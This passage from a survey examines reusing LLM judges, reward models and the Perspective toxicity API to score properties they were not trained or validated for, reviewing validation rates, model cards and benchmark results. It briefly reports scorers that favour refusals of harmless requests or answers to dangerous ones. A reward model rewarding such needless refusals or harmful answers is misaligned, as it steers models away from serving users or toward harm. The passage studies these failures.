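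Some papers use a metric without naming the property it is supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues checked every automatic metric in 50 papers to see whether the text stated what it measured. Two readers agreed that it did for only 21% of 183 metrics, and only 6% of the papers did so for every metric they used. The most popular metrics were among the worst documented. Papers named a property for BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference, only 12% of the time, and different papers named different properties, including coherence, relevance and retention of content.

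This last finding concerns automatic metrics in general and provides little direct evidence about LLM judges. But it shows an obstacle to counting off-label use, because nobody can tell whether a score suits a property that the user has not named.

Yang and colleagues found that human evaluation in dialogue research rarely covered safety, while LLM judges commonly scored helpfulness and the absence of toxic content. They counted 47 dialogue papers that used an LLM judge, mostly GPT-4 or GPT-4o, with explicit safety criteria. They recommend keeping human evaluation at least for safety.

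### Correctness judges in research on uncertainty

Some methods estimate how confident a language model is in its answer, so that users can reject the answers most likely to be wrong. Testing such a method requires knowing which answers are correct. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers in this area from 2020 to March 2026. In 61 of them (91%), an automated judge decided which answers were correct. Only 14 of those 61 (23%) compared the judge's decisions with human ones.

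The 23% figure is not directly comparable with the 37% above because Ilia and Aziz counted any automatic method as a judge, including exact matching and measures of word overlap. Only 26 of the papers used an LLM judge.

Ilia and Aziz also tested how much the judge's mistakes affect the research. Human annotators marked four small language models' answers to questions from two public datasets. Ilia and Aziz then ranked seven methods of estimating confidence, first using the human marks and then using automated judges. They scored each method by ROC-AUC, here the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than an incorrect one. In one setting, the best method scored 0.92 with the human marks but 0.81 on average with the better judges, and its average rank fell from first to 2.3. With weak judges, the best method sometimes ranked close to last.

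Judges of similar accuracy can rank methods quite differently, because the effect of a mistake depends on the confidence attached to the answer. Ilia and Aziz therefore advise researchers to validate a judge within the evaluation they plan to run, and they call reusing a published choice of judge in a different setting "a gamble". Landesberg gives similar advice about choosing between replies.

### Judges in other languages

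*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examines LLM judges applied to a different kind of text, in multiple languages or in low-resource languages (those with little data for training language models). A keyword search of titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, found 650 papers that mentioned language models and judging. Adding terms for multilingual or low-resource work left 49, and a manual review cut these to 33. Many of the 650 may not use an LLM judge at all, since they were matched only by keyword, so these counts do not give a reliable estimate of the share of judge research that is multilingual or low-resource.

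Of the 33 papers, 23 (70%) compared the judge with human ratings or other reference labels in at least one language, two tested only whether its verdicts were consistent, and eight reported no check. Validation looks better here, but the standard is looser than the one Yang and colleagues used, because it accepts reference labels that did not come from a direct human evaluation. Papers that mention judges in the title or abstract are probably also more likely to study the judge itself.

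Papers sometimes use a judge in a language without checking it there. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another used GPT-4o as the only judge of generated Nepali text and cited earlier work on the model's coverage of many languages instead of checking its verdicts. A separate test across 25 languages gives good reason to check. LLM judges had an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages.

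These two cases also show the difference between unvalidated and off-label use. The coherence judge was trained further to judge coherence in several languages, so using it in French is unchecked but not clearly off-label. GPT-4o had no Nepali grading labels to support using it as a judge of Nepali, and the fact that a model covers a language is not evidence that it grades well in it. This use was therefore off-label under the working definition, unless someone else had published a suitable validation.

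The survey classified four of its 33 papers as dealing with safety or toxicity, and three of these may point to a problem with safety scoring. They used JudgeLM, a fine-tuned judge, and reported no check of its verdicts. The fourth used specialised safety classifiers, among other models, and compared its judges with reference labels. Four papers are far too few to estimate a rate, and whether the three uses of JudgeLM were off-label depends on what its training labels recorded.

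### Reward models: downloads and uses

The surveys cover reward models even less. Yang and colleagues defined an LLM judge as a model that grades text in response to a prompt, so a reward model used for measurement would probably count as an automatic metric. Downloads give some idea of which reward models people use. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) lists 30-day downloads, recorded on 27 July 2026, for five reward models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The model card for *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) showed a comparable monthly figure that month.

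| Reward model | Monthly downloads | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 77,305 | 92.8 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 62,006 | – |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 42,101 | 90.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 634 | 87.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 437 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 84 | 95.0 |

The model with the highest benchmark score had by far the fewest downloads, perhaps because its 70 billion parameters make it expensive to run. The three popular models each have about 8 billion.

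Download counts do not show what a model is used for. A developer who trains a chatbot with the Skywork model and a researcher who uses it to grade safety both add to the same total. An automated process may also download a model repeatedly, and a team that keeps its own copy can use it for months without adding to the count.

Some uses outside training are well documented. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) lists filtering artificially generated training data, routing work between AI agents, and supervising a model's reasoning while it produces an answer. It cites earlier work on these uses but does not estimate how common they are. A filter that applies one cutoff to many prompts also has the comparability problem described earlier.

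### What the documentation covers

A model card could help users recognise an off-label use. On its card for the most downloaded model in the table, Skywork names the preference dataset it used for training and says it removed 4,957 pairs because they overlapped heavily with prompts in RewardBench. Such overlap can inflate a benchmark score, so disclosing the removal helps users interpret the model's result.

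Developers sometimes encourage wider uses. Skywork also publishes two fine-tuned judges, called Skywork-Critic, that compare pairs of texts, and its model card recommends them for "data improvement, evaluation, and reward modeling". Choosing the better of two texts is close to what these judges learned to do, but "evaluation" could cover almost any property, and the recommendation does not show that the scores suit a particular use.

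Documentation for AI models in general has covered training more often than limitations. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face from October 2022. Of these cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among cards with a section on uses, 8.1% described improper or out-of-scope uses. Both limitations and evaluation sections were more common for the 100 most downloaded models, appearing in 39% and 47% of their cards respectively. These figures are now four years old and cover every kind of AI model, so they are weak evidence about reward models today.

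More recent model cards contain more safety information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had information specifically about safety. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which states what users may and may not do with the model. Across the 500 models, the amount of safety documentation depended on the developer and was unrelated to downloads.

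Even a complete acceptable use policy might not prevent off-label scoring. These policies mainly prohibit harmful or high-risk uses, but a researcher who misreads a preference score as a safety score has usually made an honest mistake. A warning would be more useful if, following Standard 1.3 of the testing standards, it listed the likely interpretations that nobody has evaluated.

### What a direct count would need

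None of these surveys recorded what each scorer was trained to measure, so their validation rates are not rates of off-label use. They do not set an upper or lower limit on it either, because a paper without its own check may rely on a good validation published elsewhere, and a paper that checked its judge on overall quality may then have used it to score safety. The surveys of research papers also cover only NLP venues. They leave out all unpublished use inside companies and the large machine-learning conferences, which publish much of the work on reward models.

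A direct census would have to compare each use with the scorer's training and with published validation. The table lists what a coder would need to record, with Pant's safety measurement from the first section as an example.

| Item | Pant's safety measurement |
|---|---|
| Scorer and version | A reward model from OpenAssistant |
| What its training labels recorded | Human preferences, including comparisons of harmlessness |
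| Property the user claims to measure | Harmlessness |
| Kind of text | Short replies from a small language model, in English |
| Decision based on the score | Harmful if below −3 |
| Role | Measurement |
| Validation, in the paper or elsewhere | About three-quarters of safety pairs ranked correctly on RewardBench, with no test of the cutoff |

The census should count each use of a scorer separately, because one paper may use the same judge for five properties and validate it for only one. Coders could place each use in one of four groups: supported by training, supported by validation, off-label, or impossible to classify. The last group could be large, because papers rarely name the property that a metric measures. Counting these uses as off-label would exaggerate the problem, and leaving them out would hide how much is unknown.

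Coders would find it hardest to decide how much validation is enough. Researchers in the survey by Yang and colleagues often disagreed about whether a paper had validated its judge at all, and would probably disagree more about whether the validation was adequate. Coders would need a written rule for each kind of use, such as a minimum within-prompt correlation for best-of-N selection or a maximum error rate for a safety cutoff. Two people should code each use independently and publish how often they agreed.

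Surveys of how scorers are validated should work from the original papers. When Yang and colleagues tried to extract validation results with a language model, converting the papers to plain text destroyed many of the tables. The model found about four results per paper, whereas human readers found fourteen. Results for overall quality survived more often because authors tended to mention them in the text, so the automatic extraction made validation look more focused on overall quality than it was.

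The sample need not be enormous. For a simple random sample, the number of uses required is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected share of off-label uses and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. If half of all uses were off-label, a margin of five percentage points would require about 385. Several uses from one paper are likely to resemble each other, so a sample that included them would have to be larger.

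Researchers surveying the reuse of LLM judges could start with the 679 papers that Yang and colleagues identified. For reward models, they could search the full text of machine-learning papers for the names of widely downloaded models, such as Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. They could then separate the papers that used these models to train a language model from those that used their scores for something else.

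## A documented case: a comment-moderation tool that became a measure of language-model safety

Researchers have already done part of such a census for one scorer, Perspective API, a free online service that rates how toxic a text is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate readers' comments, and researchers later used it to measure the safety of language models. It works much like a safety classifier, except that its training labels recorded toxicity instead of breaches of a safety policy.

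### What Perspective learned to score

Perspective returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insults, threats and profanity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that Jigsaw trained the model on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) reports that between three and ten crowd workers rated each comment, and that a comment six out of ten called toxic received a label of 0.6.

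The toxicity construct has problems even for comments. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the rating instructions accepted either one alone. They also cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there, so toxicity may keep some readers in a discussion.

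*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) lists Jigsaw's intended uses for Perspective as assisting human moderators, giving commenters feedback and organising comments. Perspective's model card named fully automated moderation as a "use to avoid".

### From comments to language models

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to find out how easily language models produce toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages shared on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A language model received the first half as a prompt and wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. Perspective then scored every continuation. The main measure was expected maximum toxicity:

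expected maximum toxicity = (1/M) × Σᵢ max(tᵢ,₁, …, tᵢ,₂₅)

Here M is the number of prompts, and tᵢ,ⱼ is the score of the jth continuation of prompt i. The formula takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these maximums over all prompts. GPT-3 scored 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.52 after non-toxic ones. A second measure, the probability of toxicity, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-3 it was 87% after toxic prompts and 50% after non-toxic ones.

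Judging a model by its worst continuation makes sense if it will answer many people, but it also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, independently of each other, a completely harmless model would still have at least one of its 25 continuations flagged for 22% of prompts (1 − 0.99²⁵).

Gehman and colleagues did check Perspective on text written by a language model. Three of them judged the toxicity of 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation between their judgments and its scores fell from 0.83 on the documents to 0.65 on the GPT-2 texts. Using Perspective to score the toxicity of GPT-2's output was therefore not entirely off-label, although the check was small and covered only one model.

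Two years later, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark known as HELM, used Perspective to measure toxicity in the output of 30 language models. HELM found very little toxicity in its main text-generation tasks, and it ran separate tests with the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

Some users went further and treated toxicity as a measure of safety. QCRI's *Perspective API*, a page in the documentation of a model-testing suite, calls Perspective's attributes a "safety taxonomy" and reports the percentage of replies that a judge marks as safe. Jigsaw's definition does not support this reading, since a polite reply with dangerous medical advice could get a very low toxicity score.

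Developers also used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cited Perspective's ROC-AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on test sets to justify using it to classify documents. That is strong evidence of its accuracy on text like the test sets but little evidence for other documents. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) used Perspective's scores to guide an automated search for prompts that make language models produce toxic replies.

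### Counting the roles

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers, followed citations from datasets, and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They assigned each paper one role.

| Role of Perspective | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System under evaluation | 83 | 34% |
| Measure of language models' output | 61 | 25% |
| Measure of online discussion in social science | 50 | 21% |
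| Filter for training data | 29 | 12% |
| Subject of a critique | 18 | 7% |

One researcher assigned the roles by hand. A language model used as a check agreed on which papers to include 97% of the time but on their roles only 80% of the time, so the total number of papers is more reliable than the number in each role.

Not all of the papers in these counts used Perspective off-label. Many of the social science papers scored online posts, which resemble Perspective's training data, but some treated toxicity as a measure of something else. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, researchers compared Perspective with human labels of political incivility in tweets from members of Congress. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was no higher than 0.33 at any cutoff they tried.

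The table also shows that researchers both tested Perspective and used it as a standard for testing other systems. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this made some evaluations circular. Researchers labelled training data with Perspective's scores, trained models on those labels, and graded the models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes could score well because the standard contained the same mistakes.

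Tests of Perspective itself could have a similar weakness. Many toxicity benchmarks took their labels from the annotation scheme used for Perspective's training data, so a high score showed mainly that Perspective had learned that scheme. Hartmann and colleagues supported this argument with examples from the literature but did not measure how much this circularity changed published results.

### Differences between comments and generated text

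Rauh and colleagues compared what Perspective was designed for with what benchmarks of harmful text try to measure. Perspective's definition concerns harm to readers who might leave a discussion. Of the 17 benchmarks Rauh and colleagues classified, 14 dealt with harm to the people a text is about, who may never read it.

Perspective also scores text without its context. "They should all be killed" sounds like a threat on its own, but not after a sentence about buggy software experiments. Missing context is already a problem for comments and may be worse for a chatbot's reply, whose meaning often depends on the question. According to research cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would have missed anything toxic later in a long reply.

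People may also expect different things of a machine than of a person. Members of a minority group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves, but a language model cannot belong to the group. Comment moderation must take the commenter's freedom of speech into account, and Rauh and colleagues argue that this protection does not apply to a language model. Their analysis gives good reasons to expect errors but does not measure how common they are.

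### How people rated the same text

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. The first was to train it only on web documents with low Perspective scores. The second was to generate up to four continuations and use a separate classifier to choose one with low toxicity. The third, PPLM, used another classifier to steer the model during generation.

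At least three people rated each of the 300 continuations from each version of the model. They followed Jigsaw's rating instructions with small changes, so a different definition of toxicity is unlikely to explain any disagreement between the raters and Perspective. The table gives the probability of toxicity after non-toxic prompts, as measured by Perspective, and the correlation between its scores and the human ratings.

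| Version of the model | Probability of toxicity | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 22% | 0.59 |
| Filtered training data (scores up to 0.05) | 4% | 0.30 |
| Filtered training data and output | 0% | 0.17 |
| All three methods | 1% | 0.49 |

The versions Perspective scored as less toxic on average generally got lower toxicity ratings from people too. It was much less reliable on individual texts from heavily detoxified models, where human raters judged most of the continuations it rated as probably toxic to be non-toxic. The correlation between its scores and human ratings fell sharply with filtering but not with PPLM, so lower toxicity alone does not explain the drop.

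Some of the false alarms would have occurred with any imperfect classifier. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised its scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If a score s is the correct probability for such a dataset, then the probability in a collection where a share π of texts is toxic is

p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

A score of 0.75 would mean a 25% chance of toxicity if one text in ten is toxic, and about 3% if one in a hundred is, assuming the classifier separates toxic from harmless text equally well in both collections. When detoxification makes toxic text rarer, the remaining high scores therefore become less reliable, even if the classifier has not changed.

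Other errors came from what Perspective had learned. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. When the model was trained on the most strictly filtered data, the word appeared in 30.2% of high-scoring continuations. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear.

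Welbl and colleagues found a similar problem with dialect. They prompted the filtered model with tweets in African American English and with tweets in English more typical of white Americans. The probability of toxicity, based on Perspective's scores, was 22% for the first group and 14% for the second. Human raters gave the two groups average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. But they rated only 100 continuations per group, so they could have missed a small difference.

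Using Perspective as a filter also had drawbacks. The strictest cutoff was 0.05, whereas Welbl and colleagues describe a cutoff between 0.7 and 0.9 as advisable for moderating comments. It removed 78% of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as a model a third of its size. Predictions worsened most for text by and about marginalised groups. Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective as the filter because it best matched the score they would use for evaluation, which is the kind of circularity that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. The human ratings gave them a check that did not depend on Perspective.

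### Unannounced updates

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. To test the effect, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023 and reported the results in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

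They then rescored the output of the 37 models that HELM had tested by April 2023. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. With the least toxic model ranked first, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its share of toxic output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had such close scores that small changes moved them several places. The least toxic models were hardly affected.

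UDDIA, a newer detoxification method, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332 when its developers published it. A few months later, the same text scored 0.236. The original paper compared UDDIA's score with older scores copied from another study, so part of any difference between the methods could have come from changes in Perspective.

The updates probably made Perspective more accurate in many cases. For example, its score for the start of a sentence about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The mistake was comparing scores from different versions as if they came from the same one. This reliability problem would also have affected researchers who used Perspective to score comments.

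### Reasons for using it anyway

HELM's developers knew about many of these problems. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* explains that they chose Perspective because other researchers had studied it closely and its limitations were well known. Newer classifiers might have been better but had been tested less. The paper also admits that they had no precise definition of toxicity. They published all the models' output so that others could try different scorers, which allowed Pozzobon and colleagues to find the effect of the updates. This is a reasonable defence of the choice, but Perspective's biases still affect the ranking even when they are known.

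A shared scorer also lets researchers compare results across studies if the studies use it in the same way. HELM generated five continuations per prompt instead of 25, and the highest of five scores tends to be lower than the highest of 25. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealToxicityPrompts*, a page that publishes HELM's results, warns that these figures are not directly comparable with the original figures.

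Other researchers checked the scores more carefully. In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, three of the researchers labelled a sample of text and compared their majority label with Perspective's. They found some disagreements but judged the tool accurate enough for their purpose. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) used human evaluators alongside Perspective because of the tool's known biases.

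Human rating is hard to scale, and reading toxic text can be distressing. Of the annotators Welbl and colleagues surveyed, 62% said the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic language. Perspective was free and fast, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, though it did poorly in absolute terms. They also acknowledge that Jigsaw published more about its tool than most companies do, which made the flaws easier to find. The amount of criticism therefore doesn't prove that Perspective was worse than its competitors.

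### The end of the service

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will remain available until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and a change in its priorities, and it will not help users move to a replacement. Unless Jigsaw releases the model, outside researchers will be unable to score new text or repeat old measurements with Perspective after that date.

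Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. The archive cannot show which version of Perspective produced an older published result, because the service never gave users a version number.

Safety testing had already begun to move to other scorers. In November 2024 the Stanford centre behind HELM introduced a separate benchmark, *HELM Safety* (2024). One of its tests gives models blunt requests involving self-harm, violence or illegal activity, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* describes the recorded scores as judges' ratings of the replies. These ratings are closer to what most people mean by safety, but the judges also need to be validated.

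Perspective's history cannot show how often other scorers fail when researchers reuse them. Researchers studied Perspective unusually often because it was so popular, and some of its problems came from the way Jigsaw ran it. A downloaded reward model, for example, will not change without warning, although an LLM judge that a company runs online might. Circularity is a risk with toxicity classifiers, reward models and LLM judges alike, because anyone who uses one score both to build a model and to evaluate it may reward the scorer's mistakes. A check of the scorer on ordinary output may also stop being reliable once developers have used the score to change the model, so they need new human ratings of the changed model's output.

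## Preference models as safety and ethics graders: tests on labelled data

Welbl and colleagues collected new human ratings to check Perspective. It is cheaper to test a reward model on texts that already carry labels for safety or ethics. Researchers pair texts so that one is labelled better than the other, then measure how often the model scores the better one higher, as RewardBench does. Guessing would give 50%, so a result far below that means the model tends to prefer the text labelled worse.

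### Helpfulness and harmlessness models on each other's data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this kind at Anthropic. Crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot replies to produce two datasets. For the helpfulness set, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful reply. The team trained preference models on mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture.

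Models trained only on helpfulness data did significantly worse than chance on harmlessness data, and vice versa. The reason is fairly clear for the helpfulness models. When someone asks how to rob a bank, the reply with the better plan is both more helpful and more harmful, so a model trained only on helpfulness ranks the more harmful reply higher. Models trained only on harmlessness probably scored evasive replies too highly.

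Mixing the two sets largely solved the problem. The total amount of data stayed the same, so extra data cannot explain the improvement. Larger models were also less sensitive to the mixture. When the team gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that a model may in effect sort requests into reasonable and harmful ones before scoring the replies, and that larger models do this better.

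Not every pair of properties has this conflict. Large models trained on a mixture of these comparisons and human judgements of summaries did as well on each type of data as models trained on that type alone. Using a preference score to measure another property is most dangerous when the best reply on one property is often the worst on the other.

Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots because it expected a single model to struggle with the conflict between the two goals. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) tested each model on the other's data, along with two public reward models. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human choice.

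| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 74.7% |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 34.2% |
| OpenAssistant | 53.8% | 53.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% |

SteamSHP-XL, which predicts which reply people will find more helpful, shows the same pattern that Bai and colleagues found. It does reasonably well on Anthropic's helpfulness data but far worse than chance on the harmlessness data.

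Meta's own models show a milder version of this, partly because both were trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model also trained on Meta's safety comparisons and on public datasets, whereas helpfulness data made up just 10% of the safety model's mixture. This probably explains why the helpfulness model performs well on the safety data, while the safety model performs poorly on helpfulness.

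The helpfulness model's 62.8% score on safety is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 18% of the pairs in Meta's safety data had one safe and one unsafe reply. Both replies were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. If the test pairs had a similar make-up, most of the score reflects which reply people preferred when both were safe or both were unsafe, and a helpfulness model can often predict that.

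### Testing on requests of only one kind

A scorer can also fail when the property stays the same but the text changes. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, using labels from workers who had tried to make a chatbot misbehave and then rated the result. They used this scorer to test whether chatbots became safer when their training included examples of refusals.

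Bianchi and colleagues' harmfulness scorer gave sensible results on malicious instructions. But it also marked harmless replies as harmful when the instruction was ordinary or asked for safe advice, such as why people should cycle instead of driving to reduce pollution. The team thinks this happened because every question in the training data was hostile, which left no examples of ordinary help. They added 2,000 helpful examples labelled as harmless and trained a new version, which gave the ordinary replies low harmfulness scores. Their earlier conclusions about the chatbots still held. They could spot the error only because they had included harmless instructions in the evaluation.

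Bianchi and colleagues also used an OpenAssistant preference model, apparently the earlier of the two that Revel and colleagues examined. It generally favoured the safety-tuned chatbots on malicious instructions, even though Revel and colleagues found that it slightly rewarded harm when other features were equal. Both findings could be correct, because the safety-tuned chatbots had learned from refusals written by GPT-3.5, and the preference model may have rewarded the chatbots' polished writing rather than their safety. If so, it might not favour the safer chatbot over one that wrote harmful replies equally well.

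RewardBench includes dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* and found three patterns in the safety results, each represented by one model below. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is a chatbot, but it can also serve as a reward model because DPO training implicitly defines a score for each reply.

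| Scorer | Refusal ranked higher, dangerous requests | Refusal ranked higher, offensive requests | Answer ranked higher, harmless requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 97.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 21.0% | 94.8% |

ArmoRM and Qwen look equally good on dangerous requests alone, but the last column shows that Qwen's score often favours refusals of harmless requests. UltraRM has the opposite fault of favouring answers to dangerous requests, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a focus on helpfulness with little attention to safety.

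### Twenty-seven scorers on safety, moral norms and ethics

Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran a much broader test in 2026 on 16 dedicated reward models and 11 chatbots trained by DPO or similar methods. They studied five of the reward models in depth because these had high RewardBench scores and were widely used.

Existing datasets had to be converted into the format that reward models take, which is one prompt with two possible replies. This was simple for safety because a synthetic dataset from the company Gretel already contained 1,183 risky prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe reply.

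The conversion was less natural for *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 12,000 short narratives, each written by crowdworkers around a social norm. Each story gives a situation, a person's goal, and two actions that achieve it, one respecting the norm and one breaking it, each with its consequence. In one story, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush. He either buys a new one and gets a compliment on his shiny teeth, or uses his partner's and gets thrown out of the house. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used 1,000 stories in their test, with the situation and goal as the prompt and each action with its consequence as a reply. They left out the norm to see whether the score would favour acceptable behaviour without a stated rule.

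The third dataset, ETHICS, contains more than 130,000 examples in five parts named after ideas in moral philosophy. For *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected judgements from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. They discarded examples on which people disagreed, so the dataset contains clear cases rather than moral dilemmas.

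The five reward models produced these results.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Safety | Moral Stories | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.0 | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 92.2% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.5 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 87.9% | 88.0% | 75.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 72.1% |

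All five models did far better than chance on every test, which supports reusing them. But their ranking changes from test to test. Skywork is best on safety and fourth on ETHICS, Eurus is best on Moral Stories and worst on safety, and INF-ORM leads on RewardBench but on none of the three new tests. Developers therefore cannot safely choose a scorer for one of these properties by its results on another.

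Some changes in rank are too small to matter. With 1,183 safety pairs, the margin of error for each model is about two percentage points, so ArmoRM and Eurus are effectively tied on safety. Skywork's lead over the others is more convincing. All five models were chosen because they were strong, and modest differences can change the ranking of models of similar quality.

At least two of these models were trained partly for safety, so the safety results do not show that a pure preference score measures safety. InternLM2's developers deliberately balanced helpfulness and harmlessness in its training data, and Eurus's developers included a safety dataset. UltraRM-13B, from the wider pool, is a better example of off-label use. It ranked only 31.9% of the safety pairs correctly, and it also did poorly on RewardBench's dangerous requests.

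The models also recognised the safest replies more accurately for some risks than for others. Accuracy for information hazards, such as leaking personal data, ranged from 90.5% to 96.4%. For discrimination it ranged from 76.4% to 85.7%, and this was the weakest category for four of the five models. Like other pairwise results, these do not justify setting a score above which a reply counts as safe.

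### Low scores caused by the test

All five models score between 70% and 75% on ETHICS overall, but the results are less stable when split into the dataset's five parts.

| Part of ETHICS | What the label records | Pairs | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Which character trait fits a description | 7,804 | 93–98% |
| Deontology | Which excuse or duty is reasonable | 3,267 | 86–94% |
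| Justice | Which claim about fair treatment is reasonable | 1,662 | 84–91% |
| Commonsense | Which action is not clearly wrong | 3,109 | 48–72% |
| Utilitarianism | Which situation is more pleasant | 9,078 | 42–56% |

The names of the parts can mislead. One item in the virtue part describes someone who vacuums the living room every hour, with "obsessed" labelled a correct trait and "selfish" an incorrect one. A scorer can get this right by understanding the description, without judging whether the behaviour is good. In the utilitarianism part, the scorer picks which of two events is nicer for the person involved, such as eating a sour apple or eating a laundry pod. A perfect score would be little evidence of how a reward model weighs one person's welfare against another's.

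Ghazaryan and Dönmez checked the test and traced most of the problem in the last two rows to how they had presented the examples. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that strong reward models have almost no grasp of what is pleasant or acceptable. INF-ORM, the model with the highest RewardBench score, got just 41.7% of the utilitarianism pairs right, even on the ordinary version of the test rather than the harder one.

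In the original format, the prompt asked whether "the following situation" was pleasant for the person, and the situation appeared as the chatbot's reply. The question therefore came without a situation, and neither reply answered it. A reward model has learned to score replies to requests, so its score for a reply like "I learned that I have cancer on my birthday" may have little to do with pleasantness. The revised prompt asked the chatbot to describe a situation that a person would find pleasant, so the more pleasant situation was the better reply.

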